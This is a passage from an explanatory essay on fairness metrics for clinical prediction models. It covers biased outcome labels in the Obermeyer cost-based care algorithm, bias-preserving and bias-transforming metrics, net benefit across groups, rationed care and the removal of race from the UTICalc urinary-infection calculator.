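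The reply is right about where many differences in risk come from, but it does not support parity in the two-group example. If injustice has given group B more heart disease, its patients have an especially strong claim to treatment. Treating patients according to risk gives group B twice as much treatment as group A, while equal sensitivity or equal shares could require the clinic to stop treating some of the people injustice has made ill. Likewise, learning that their higher risk had a social cause would not help the 14% of Asian patients who miss diabetes screening.

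The reply is much stronger when a model predicts how well a treatment will work, because a disadvantaged group may then receive less of it. Chakradeo and colleagues describe a 2007 calculator that estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier cesarean. It used race and ethnicity, and gave African American and Hispanic women lower chances. Doctors who relied on it steered non-White women disproportionately toward repeat cesareans, which carry higher surgical risks and a slower recovery. These groups' lower success rates probably reflected differences in income, education and insurance. In 2021, the calculator's developers published a version without race.

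Calibration would not have prevented this harm. Even if the lower estimates had matched past births perfectly, those births took place under unequal conditions, and doctors were using the estimates to discourage women from an option that might have been good for them. The same problem can arise when a hospital gives its last intensive-care bed to the patient most likely to survive, because people who arrive sicker after poor earlier care will more often go without. Giving groups equal shares of beds would help them, but some patients would probably die as a result, and neither calibration nor a parity metric can determine whether that is acceptable.

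Risk may also be the wrong thing to compare when a disease is more dangerous for one group. Coots and colleagues (2025) note that Black women in the US get breast cancer less often than White women but die from it at a 40% higher rate. A clinic that used one threshold for the risk of getting breast cancer would tend to offer Black women less screening or prevention. If earlier detection saves more lives among Black women, the benefit B in the threshold formula is larger for them and their threshold should be lower. But if the extra deaths come from worse treatment after diagnosis, more screening may do little, and the hospital should improve the treatment.

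Which of these situations a clinic faces depends on why the groups differ, and Hardt and colleagues proved that the reason cannot be determined from group fairness metrics. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend that developers work with patient advocates and civil society organizations to find out how past inequities affected the data and what happens to patients after a prediction. They add that the right conclusion may sometimes be not to use an algorithm.

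## When the recorded outcome is itself biased

In the two-group example, the clinic's records correctly showed who had a heart attack or stroke. Real records are often less reliable. An outcome label is the recorded result that developers train a model to predict and then use to judge its predictions. It exists only because somebody diagnosed, billed for or reported something, which may happen more often for one group than another.

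Equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all measure a model against this label as if it were correct. Suppose a disease affects 100 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups. Doctors have diagnosed 90 of those 100 in group A but only 50 in group B, whose members see doctors less often. Developers train a model on these diagnoses, so it is best at recognizing the kind of patient who gets diagnosed.

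| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, diagnosed and flagged | 72 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Ill, undiagnosed and flagged | 2 of 10 | 10 of 50 |
| Sensitivity measured against diagnoses | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity measured against illness | 74% | 50% |

Measured against the records, the model satisfies equal opportunity exactly, yet it misses half of the ill people in group B and only a quarter of those in group A. The 10 undiagnosed people in group B whom it correctly flags count as false alarms. A model calibrated to these records would give group B an average predicted risk of 5%, although 10% of its members are ill.

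### Arrests, bills and diagnoses

A proxy label is a recorded outcome that developers use in place of the one that matters. The COMPAS data used new arrests in place of new offenses, and clinical datasets use similar substitutes for illness.

| Proxy label | Stands in for | What must happen before it enters the record |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | A new offense | Police suspect someone and make an arrest |
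| Cost of care | Illness | The patient reaches care and someone bills for it |
| Diagnosis code | Illness | A doctor sees the patient, recognizes the disease and records it |
| Test order | Need for a test | A doctor thinks the test worthwhile, and the patient can get it |

Arrest records and medical records tend to be biased in opposite directions. Heavier policing adds arrests to a group's record and raises its risk scores, while poorer access to care leaves a group with fewer bills and diagnoses and lowers its scores. Both errors can harm a disadvantaged group, because a high score can keep a defendant in jail and a low score can keep a patient from getting help. An auditor who has learned from COMPAS to look for scores that are too high may therefore miss patients whose scores are too low.

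Even an accurate label can reflect injustice. Kusner and Loftus gave an example in a 2020 comment in *Nature*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprinted in a course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. If employers discriminate against disabled people, some disabled borrowers will be unable to repay their loans. The record of missed payments is correct, but the equal opportunity metric does not capture the unfairness behind it. In medicine, a model can still direct care to people whom poverty has made ill if their illness is recorded. If poverty has also kept them from seeing doctors, their illness goes unrecorded and the model will direct care elsewhere.

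### Choosing patients by cost

Illness was missing from the recorded outcome in a case that made bias in clinical algorithms widely known. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care management programs. These programs give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million people a year.

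The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the program and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

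The researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the hospital's records to find out whether equal scores meant equal need. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results at the same score, including signs of more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anemia. The difference in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in the risk of death.

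Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The disparity came from the label. The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups.

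| At the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

A hospital that checked the algorithm's calibration by race against its own label, cost, would have found differences of 3% to 4% and probably approved it. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an algorithm that predicts cost accurately must give them lower scores than equally ill White patients.

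Insurance does not remove every obstacle to care. Obermeyer and colleagues mention transportation, job and child-care demands, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. In the hospital's data, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

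The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy label because it depends on diagnosis codes. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), so doctors had fewer chances to diagnose them, and the real difference in illness may be larger than the study found. Laboratory results are less prone to this problem, although they exist only for patients who had tests ordered.

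### Changing the label

Predicting cost made some sense, since the programs exist partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to judge ten of the most widely used algorithms. However, the programs work mainly by preventing crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care. Extra care would not always help a patient whose costs are already high.

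Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. They compared the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
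| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model on chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected, but the model found less of the spending while finding more of the illness. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might reasonably prefer a model trained on avoidable cost, which still selected about 50% more Black patients than the one trained on total cost.

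Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They did not need to add race to the model, set a separate threshold for each group or penalize the model for violating a parity metric. These results come from past data and do not show how much patients' health would improve.

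### Would a label-free metric have caught it?

Matos and colleagues use this case as a hypothetical example in which a performance-independent metric, one that needs no outcome label, might have revealed the disparity earlier. The best-known such metric is demographic parity, and the published figures are enough to estimate what it would have shown.

Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those automatically identified for the program. If the cutoff selected 3% of patients overall, it selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. A demographic parity check would have shown a gap in favor of Black patients, and software that accepts selection-rate ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 would have reported unfairness to White patients. Closing that gap would have cut the Black share of those identified to 11.9%, whereas the simulation of equal need put it at 46.5%.

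A group's average number of chronic conditions does not determine how many of its members belong among the sickest 3%. Black patients had 1.9 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 1.2 for White patients, or about 1.6 times as many. The algorithm also selected Black patients about 1.6 times as often, so the gap in selection rates would have looked proportionate to a careful developer who compared the averages.

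A higher selection rate for one group could mean that the group is sicker and gets the right amount of help, that it is sicker and gets too little, or that it is no sicker and gets too much. Demographic parity can't distinguish these cases. The metric is more useful when a clinic has independent evidence that two groups need equal care. For example, if a health survey found the same rate of diabetes in two neighborhoods, but a model flagged people in one at half the rate of the other, the clinic would have good reason to suspect the records.

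Conditional demographic parity, which Matos and colleagues call conditional statistical parity, would have done better, because it compares only patients who are alike in some stated respect. The following invented numbers show how it can reverse the verdict:

| | White patients flagged | Black patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Not seriously ill | 9 of 900 (1%) | 7 of 700 (1%) |
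| All | 49 of 1,000 (4.9%) | 67 of 1,000 (6.7%) |

The model flags Black patients more often overall, but it flags seriously ill Black patients only half as often as seriously ill White patients. The real algorithm probably behaved similarly, since care for Black patients cost less than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses.

The suggestion by Matos and colleagues is therefore right for conditional demographic parity, if someone chooses the right condition. A developer who compared patients with similar past spending could easily have missed the bias. Comparing equally ill patients would have required a measure of illness other than cost, and the developer could then have checked calibration against that measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Better information about patients' health exposed the bias, and a metric that uses labels could use that information too.

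### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

A fairness metric relies on the recorded outcome being correct if a model that predicts that outcome perfectly will always satisfy the metric. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) calls such metrics bias-preserving and the others bias-transforming. It classifies 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review as bias-preserving, including equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. Demographic parity and conditional demographic parity are bias-transforming. A perfect model fails demographic parity if the recorded outcome is more common in one group, and fails conditional demographic parity if the outcome is more common in one group among otherwise similar people.

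A model that perfectly predicted which patients will be the most expensive would therefore pass all 13 tests and still overlook sicker Black patients. The impossibility theorems about fairness metrics do not apply to this model because they exclude perfect prediction. Choosing between equalized odds and predictive parity determines how a model's errors are distributed across groups, but both metrics rely on the label being correct.

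The names "bias preserving" and "bias transforming" make the first type of fairness metric sound worse than the second. Wachter and colleagues define bias neutrally, as any systematic preference for giving positive decisions to one group. They then argue that many past preferences were unjust. Their argument is strongest when the label records someone's decision, such as whom a manager hired or which patients a doctor referred. It is weaker for a label such as death in hospital, since older patients do die more often.

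Matos and colleagues, who adopt the distinction, give prostate biopsy as a case where a bias-preserving metric is justified. (Russell is an author of both papers.) A biopsy reliably shows whether a man has aggressive cancer, so the label can be trusted for men who have had a biopsy. But doctors do not biopsy everyone, and some groups may have less access to follow-up testing. Matos and colleagues therefore suggest conditional statistical parity as an additional check. If known risk factors do not explain why a model flags one group more often, the developers may have missed a risk factor or collected an unrepresentative sample.

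The argument that conditional demographic parity fits European Union law rests on the ban on indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Once a claimant shows such a disadvantage, the organization must prove that the practice serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. Wachter and colleagues argue that if a court accepts a justification, such as a difference in salary, decisions should be independent of group membership among people with similar salaries, as conditional demographic parity requires. The earlier paper *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) connected EU case law with fairness metrics and proposed conditional demographic disparity, which measures how much of a gap remains after accounting for such factors.

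Equalized odds has the same form as conditional demographic parity, with the recorded outcome as the condition. Wachter and colleagues conclude that an organization using equalized odds has already decided that the recorded outcome justifies any difference between groups, and may have to defend that decision in court. They think the defense will be difficult where past discrimination is well known, because a claimant could argue that a bias-transforming metric was a less harmful alternative. Their argument is not settled law, and they acknowledge that EU courts do not expect exact demographic parity and also consider how serious the harm is and how many people it affects.

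Bias-transforming metrics have their own risks. Wachter and colleagues warn that enforcing demographic parity in lending could give loans to people who can't repay them and leave disadvantaged groups worse off. Developers could also choose the condition that makes their model look best. But they have to name the condition, so regulators and the people affected can dispute it.

Bias-preserving metrics are also hard to check once an organization starts using a model, because banks and employers never learn how rejected applicants would have done. Hospitals can check somewhat more, since they may learn that an unflagged patient died or came to the emergency room, but they have no biopsy results for patients nobody biopsied.

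### When equal performance misleads

Even with accurate labels, a good model can be more sensitive in one group than another, as the two-group example showed. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) used causal diagrams to work out how an ideal model should perform in each group, depending on why the groups differ.

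In one of their simulated scenarios, called covariate shift, the groups differ only in a measurement X, which could be a blood marker. X averages −2 in group 0 and 0 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The outcome depends on X in the same way for everyone:

P(outcome) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5X))

In either group, someone with X = 0 has a 50% risk and someone with X = −2 has a 27% risk, and an ideal model predicts exactly these risks. At the researchers' 50% cutoff, it flags everyone with X above 0, which is half of group 1 but only about 2% of group 0. Its sensitivity is therefore about 60% in group 1 and 4% in group 0.

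Pfohl and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether a gap has this innocent explanation by recalculating the model's performance on the whole population, weighted so that its mix of X values matches one group's. In this scenario, the population weighted to resemble group 0 also has a sensitivity of about 4%, so the difference in X accounts for the gap. If the two figures had differed, the outcome would have depended on something besides X that varies between groups, and a model that used group membership could have predicted it better. Passing the check does not show that the model is good, because a very inaccurate model that ignores group membership would also pass.

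The same method gives a different expectation when the disease causes the measurement, as when a tumor raises a blood marker. If the disease is more common in one group but affects the marker in the same way in both, any model that uses only the marker should have equal sensitivity in each group. A gap in sensitivity would suggest that the disease looks different in one group, or that doctors recorded it differently. A clinician may be able to say which scenario fits a particular disease, but no one can tell from the performance figures alone.

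Uneven selection is harder to detect. In another simulation, everyone without the outcome has an 80% chance of entering the dataset. People with the outcome have a 50% chance in group 0 and only a 25% chance in group 1, as might happen if many ill people in group 1 never reached the hospital. An ideal model trained on this dataset, with group membership as an input, would give these estimates:

| True risk | Estimate for group 0 | Estimate for group 1 |
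|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 24% |
| 20% | 14% | 7% |
| 10% | 6% | 3% |

The estimates come from multiplying the odds of the outcome by 0.5/0.8 in group 0 and by 0.25/0.8 in group 1. Within the dataset, the model is perfectly calibrated for both groups. But if doctors treat patients whose estimated risk is at least 10%, they will treat a person in group 0 whose true risk is 20% and turn away a person in group 1 with the same true risk. Collecting more data in the same way would not reveal the error. Detecting it requires outside information, such as a survey that tests people whether or not they have come to the hospital.

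Pfohl and colleagues (2025) tested their theory on simulated data and on US census data about income and health insurance, but not on clinical predictions. In their analysis of covariate shift, they also assume that predicting the label as accurately as possible is good for every group, and they warn against taking this for granted. That assumption was false for the algorithm that chose patients by cost, because a more accurate prediction of cost would still have ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients.

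## Equal error rates and patient outcomes

An accurate prediction helps patients only if acting on it benefits them. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children aged 2 to 23 months. They are too young to give a urine sample on demand, so the calculator recommends collecting one with a catheter, a tube into the bladder, when the risk is 2% or higher. About 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have a urinary tract infection. The 2018 version has a sensitivity of about 95% and a false-positive rate of about 65%, so doctors following it would catheterize roughly 67 infected and 605 uninfected children out of every 1,000.

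Those 605 children undergo an uncomfortable procedure that does not benefit them, whereas a borrower who gets a loan after a mistaken prediction at least receives the money. Unlike a loan, then, a positive prediction in a clinic is not a good in itself.

### Patients who want an accurate answer

Paulus and Kent distinguish polar from non-polar predictions in *Predictably unequal*. A prediction is polar if the person it concerns would always prefer a higher score, or always a lower one. Defendants want low recidivism scores and borrowers want high credit ratings, even if those scores are wrong. A prediction is non-polar if the person is best off with an accurate one. Someone deciding whether to take a statin gains nothing from an estimate that is too high or too low, and their doctor also wants an accurate estimate.

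Paulus and Kent argue that fairness is at issue when people have competing claims, so fairness metrics are relevant to polar predictions, which involve such claims. For non-polar predictions, they think the model only needs to predict well in every group and use a label that means the same thing in each.

Hospitals use some predictions to ration donor organs, intensive-care beds and places in disease management programs, and a patient who needs one of these wants a high score. Doctors and officials use others to decide whom to investigate for child abuse, commit to psychiatric care or quarantine, and almost everyone would want a low score for those.

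Borrowed parity metrics fit polar decisions better. Screening families for child abuse resembles a bail decision, because an investigation burdens parents who have done nothing wrong. If one group has a higher false-positive rate, a larger share of its innocent parents bear that burden. Rationed care can resemble lending. Suppose two groups need a program equally often, but the model detects need less well in one. A hospital could lower that group's threshold, as Hardt and colleagues proposed for lenders, but other patients would then lose their places.

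Paulus and Kent call their framework simplified and provisional, and the same estimate can serve both polar and non-polar decisions. Doctors use kidney function equations to choose drug doses, where the patient needs an accurate estimate, and to set transplant priority, where a patient may be better off with an estimate that is too low. Doctors can also make a prediction polar by how they use it. When they used the calculator for vaginal birth after a cesarean to steer women with low scores toward surgery, a woman who wanted a vaginal birth needed a high score. A hospital therefore has to ask what patients want from each decision, and the answers may differ for the same model.

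### Net benefit in the two groups

For a non-polar decision such as prescribing statins, a clinic can measure directly how much good its decisions do. Net benefit puts necessary and unnecessary treatments on one scale. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in the journal *Medical Decision Making* in 2006, so it did not have to travel to reach the clinic. For N patients and a decision threshold t,

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

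where TP is the number of true positives and FP the number of false positives. The weight t / (1 − t) is the harm of an unnecessary treatment relative to the benefit of a necessary one, which is 0.081 at a threshold of 7.5%.

At that threshold, the clinic in the two-group example treats 50 people in group A who would have a heart attack or stroke and 250 who would not:

0.050 − 0.250 × 0.081 = 0.030

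In group B, it treats 120 who would and 480 who would not:

0.120 − 0.480 × 0.081 = 0.081

(The match with the weight is a coincidence.) A net benefit of 0.030 is as good as treating 30 people in every 1,000 who need it and nobody who does not. The same calculation for other policies gives:

| Policy | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | −0.012 | 0.057 |
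| Treat everyone above 7.5% | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| Equalize sensitivity by treating 500 more people in group A | 0 | 0.081 |
| Equalize sensitivity by treating 200 fewer people in group B | 0.030 | 0.076 |

If the clinic raises group A's sensitivity to match group B's, group A does no better than if the clinic treated nobody. The 500 extra patients each have a 2% risk and lose 0.059 on average, which cancels the other 300 patients' gains. Lowering group B's sensitivity instead reduces the benefit by only 0.005 per patient. A clinic that had to satisfy equal opportunity would therefore do the least harm by withholding statins from patients in the sicker group.

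Requiring equal net benefit instead would be a mistake, because group B has twice as many heart attacks and strokes, so treatment can do more good there. Even a perfect model would have a net benefit of 0.064 in group A and 0.128 in group B. A better comparison is how much the model improves on the best policy without a model. The model adds 0.030 in group A, where that policy is to treat nobody, and 0.024 in group B, where it is to treat everybody. By this comparison, the model is slightly more useful to group A, although group B has the higher net benefit.

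Net benefit also assumes that a necessary treatment is worth the same in every group. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption can mislead, using published results for SCORE2, a European model of cardiovascular risk, at an illustrative threshold of 3%.

| Net benefit | SCORE2 | Treat everybody |
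|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.0589 | 0.0605 |
| Women | 0.0324 | 0.0289 |
| Both | 0.0456 | 0.0447 |

For the whole population, using SCORE2 looks better than treating everybody. But in the trials that Wang and colleagues cite, the same reduction in cholesterol lowered risk by 28% in men and only 15% in women, so a necessary treatment did almost twice as much for a man. When they weighted the results by this difference, SCORE2 was still slightly better. If the reduction in women had been 12%, treating everybody would have done more good overall, even though the pooled net benefit would still have been higher for SCORE2.

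Weighting the groups differently can reverse the result only when different policies are better for different groups, so a clinic should calculate net benefit in each group before combining the results. The conclusion about equal sensitivity in the two-group example is therefore fairly secure, because both ways of achieving it harm one group without helping the other. Wang and colleagues also suggest that SCORE2's poor result in men may come from miscalibration, which developers with access to the data could correct.

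### Training a heart-risk model for equal error rates

The two-group example uses invented numbers and a perfectly calibrated model. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, measured net benefit using US insurance records of about 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. Their models predicted whether a person would have a heart attack, a stroke or fatal heart disease within ten years. Pfohl and colleagues estimated that 8.3% of Asian patients and 13.6% of Black patients had one of these events, with the other groups in between.

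The study compared ordinary training on everyone's records with five alternatives. One trained a separate model for each group, two penalized the model for performing unequally across groups, and two gave extra weight during training to whichever group the model was serving worst. The last two address a common objection to parity metrics, since they try to help the worst-served group without making the model worse for the others.

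None of the five alternatives consistently gave every group more net benefit than ordinary training, at a threshold of either 7.5% or 20%. Some gave small gains to particular groups, but these came from better calibration. The researchers then adjusted each model's threshold to correct for miscalibration. For example, if 7.5% of the patients with an estimate of 9% had the outcome, the treatment threshold would move from 7.5% to 9%. After this correction, no alternative beat ordinary training for any group.

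In another experiment, the researchers penalized violations of equalized odds, using five penalty strengths. Ordinary training had produced the highest sensitivity and false-positive rate among Black patients and the lowest among Asian patients, as expected when base rates differ. Strong penalties removed these gaps but reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. They pushed everyone's estimated risk toward the average, so the model overestimated the risk of healthier patients and underestimated the risk of sicker ones. Adjusting the thresholds to correct for this restored most of the lost net benefit but also brought back the gaps in error rates.

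Mild penalties did little or no harm. They improved calibration because the ordinary model had overestimated risk in every group, a reason unrelated to equal error rates. Developers therefore cannot assume that ordinary training produces a well-calibrated model.

Pfohl and colleagues are explicit that their conclusion needs several assumptions:

- The records miss heart attacks and strokes equally often in every group.
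- The clinic can treat everyone above the threshold.
- A statin lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, which they estimated at 27.5%, and does the same harm whatever a person's risk.
- The people who left the records early can be represented by similar people who stayed.

The results depend heavily on the last assumption, because about 82% of patients left the insurer, died of other causes or started a statin within ten years. The researchers gave more weight to similar patients whose outcomes they knew, which works only if the recorded characteristics explain who left.

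The third assumption gives the threshold a concrete meaning. If a statin removes 27.5% of a person's risk, someone at 7.5% lowers their risk by about 2.1 percentage points by taking one. Setting the threshold at 7.5% therefore treats the burden of taking a statin as equal to about 2.1 points of extra risk. People who mind taking a daily pill more than that should have a higher threshold, and if one group tends to mind more, a single threshold will not suit everyone.

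The first assumption fails for algorithms like the one that predicted cost instead of illness. In such cases, Pfohl and colleagues recommend checking calibration against an outcome that the records measure equally well in every group, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions. They do not recommend equalized odds here either.

### Counting the burden of disease

Net benefit measures what a model adds and leaves out how ill a group was to begin with. If a clinic treats nobody, net benefit is zero in every group, although the sicker group suffers more from the lack of treatment. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose a version that includes this burden:

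subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

π is the group's base rate, and λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment removes, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure. The score is 1 for a group in which nobody gets the disease and 0 for a group in which everybody gets it and nobody is treated.

In the two-group example, with λ set to 0.275 for statins, the model raises group A's score from 0.936 without treatment to 0.944, and group B's from 0.872 to 0.894. Group B gains more but remains worse off, and the gap shrinks from 0.064 to 0.050. If the clinic then equalized sensitivity by treating 500 more people in group A, the gap would shrink to 0.042, but only because group A's score would fall back to 0.936, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement.

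Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found the same problem with real data. Their diabetes models predicted which participants in UK Biobank, a research database, would develop type 2 diabetes within five years. People with a risk above 15% would join a diet and exercise program. The researchers set λ to 0.58 because such a program had reduced new cases of diabetes by 58%. The table gives the subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people.

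| Ethnicity | Treat nobody | Use the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The model in the table used ethnicity as an input and narrowed the gap between White and Asian people by 48, from 421 to 373 (95% confidence interval for the change: 32 to 66). A model without ethnicity gave Asian people 32 fewer, more than half of their gain. Most of the gap remained with either model, because better prediction can do little about the reasons diabetes is more common in some groups.

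The researchers also tested a policy of enrolling a random 5% of people, which they called "purely fair." Apart from chance, this policy gives every group a sensitivity and a false-positive rate of about 5%, so it satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It also narrowed the gap between White and Asian people by 25, but it did so by leaving both groups worse off than if nobody had joined the program. Most people it enrolled were never going to develop diabetes, and this was especially true of White people, who lost the most.

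A clinic that compares subgroup net benefit should therefore check that each group does better with the model than without it before looking at the gap between groups. The method also depends on the values chosen for the threshold and λ, and the researchers used the same values for every ethnic group. If the program worked less well for Asian people, their real gain would be smaller than 55. Wang and colleagues add that subgroup net benefit has a version of the problem they found in ordinary net benefit, because it assumes that the difference between being healthy and being ill without treatment is equally large in every group.

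### When places run out

A clinic that can treat everyone above the threshold can choose the best policy for each group separately, and no group has to lose for another to gain. This is no longer true when treatment is scarce. Suppose the clinic in the two-group example can afford statins for only 400 people. Treatment does the most good for the 400 patients at 30% risk, of whom 100 are in group A and 300 in group B. Treating them gives a sensitivity of 47% in group A and 70% in group B.

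When care is rationed, patients in group A have a competing claim to places. But to equalize sensitivity, the clinic would have to take 60 places from patients in group B at 30% risk and give them to patients in group A at 10% risk. It would then treat 108 of the people who will have a heart attack or stroke, down from 120, and the sicker group would lose places to the healthier one. Equal opportunity can therefore work against the people with the greatest need, even when care is rationed. The metric is easier to defend when both groups are equally ill and the model is worse at recognizing illness in one of them.

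Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied scarcity in lung cancer screening, using 480,488 UK Biobank participants divided into fifths by neighborhood deprivation. At the usual threshold of a 1.5% risk within six years, their model selected about 4.8% of people for a scan. The most deprived fifth gained 5.0 per 10,000 in subgroup net benefit, more than any other fifth.

They then supposed that only 3% of people could be scanned. The clinic could use the same higher threshold for everybody, or keep a lower one for the most deprived fifth and raise it further for the rest. They compared the choices on the benefit to the most deprived fifth and the average benefit to everybody. Among the choices that no other choice beat on both measures, the first varied by 4.2 per 10,000 and the second by only 0.8. With scans for 1% of people, the figures were 2.8 and 0.7.

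The differences in average benefit are very small in absolute terms, as the researchers say, but so was the screening program's average benefit. If the fifths were equal in size, it was below 3 per 10,000 even without a cap, so a loss of 0.8 per 10,000 is more than a quarter of it. Some people would accept that loss to help the most deprived, on the principle of doing the best for the worst-off group (maximin), and others would not. A health service can use the calculation to see how much average benefit it would lose under each choice, and adding scans would reduce the loss.

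### Removing race from UTICalc

UTICalc's 2018 version used five yes-or-no facts about a child, including whether the child was Black. In 2022 its developers removed race and added two other facts, a previous urinary infection and a fever lasting at least 48 hours. Anderson and colleagues, including one of those developers, tested both versions on 292 children, 112 of them Black. They compared sensitivity between Black children and the rest, then estimated how the children would fare.

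The estimate comes from a decision tree with two choices, whether to catheterize a child and whether to give antibiotics. Each possible outcome has an assigned value between 0 and 1. A child's expected utility is the average of these values, weighted by likelihood, and expected-utility parity compares average expected utility across groups.

| | 2018 version | 2022 version | p-value for the change |
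|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in sensitivity | 44 points | 14 points | below 0.0001 |
| Gap in expected utility | −0.0151 | −0.0068 | 0.44 |
| Share of children catheterized | 59% | 56% | 0.65 |

The new version is much fairer by the equal opportunity metric, but Anderson and colleagues found no significant change in expected-utility parity and concluded that fairer predictions had not made outcomes fairer.

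The general point is sound, but this study is weak evidence for it. The gap in expected utility fell by more than half, and a p-value of 0.44 means that the data cannot rule out chance, not that nothing changed. The researchers also calculated their p-values from samples of only 100 children at a time, which makes a real change harder to detect. Their figures are hard to reconcile as well, because they report a change of 0.0083 with a standard deviation of 0.0027, and a change three times its standard deviation would normally be significant.

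The utilities are a bigger problem because they come from medical bills. A visit costs $900 without a catheter and about $1,324 with one, and antibiotics cost $4. A missed infection is counted as another $900 visit and $4 of antibiotics. The bills don't include the discomfort of the catheter, the extra days of fever or any damage to the child's kidneys. The researchers then transformed the costs with a formula tuned to make catheterizing and not catheterizing equally good at a 2% risk. They also had to exclude the option of giving antibiotics without a test, because it always had the highest utility.

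The negative signs in the table mean that, by this measure, Black children did slightly better than the others under both versions. That is odd if the older version missed more of their infections. The reason may be that fewer Black children in the data had an infection, so fewer of them were harmed by one.

The new version changed the recommendation for 77 of the 292 children. Among Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and seven lost one. Among other children, eight gained one and 35 lost one. The gap in sensitivity could have narrowed because doctors would find more infections in Black children, miss more in the others, or both. Unlike the gap in sensitivity, net benefit could distinguish these possibilities. At a 2% threshold, finding one infection justifies up to 49 unnecessary catheters, so the 20 additional catheters for Black children would be worthwhile if they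 led to even one more diagnosis. The 27 fewer for the other children would be a mistake if they led to one more missed infection. With so few children, a single infection in either group could decide whether the change helped that group.

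## Which ethical principles could justify a metric

In the lung cancer example, a health service had to choose between slightly more benefit on average and more benefit for its most deprived patients. That is an ethical choice, and using any fairness metric means assuming an answer to a similar question. An ethical justification for a metric needs a principle about what people owe one another, an argument that the principle applies to the decision at hand, and an argument that a clinic with a better score comes closer to what the principle requires.

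Hardt and colleagues justified equal sensitivity in lending on the principle that the lender should bear the losses from uncertain predictions. In a clinic, patients would bear most of the burden, so a hospital needs a different reason for wanting equal sensitivity.

### A metric that does not track its principle

A metric can also rest on a good principle that clearly applies and still measure the wrong thing. The equity-scaled AUROC, from the glaucoma research, is an example. The idea behind it is that a diagnostic model should work as well for one group as for another, which is a reasonable thing to want for a disease that can blind anyone diagnosed too late. The formula is

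equity-scaled AUROC = overall AUROC / (1 + D)

where D is the sum of the gaps between each group's AUROC and the overall AUROC.

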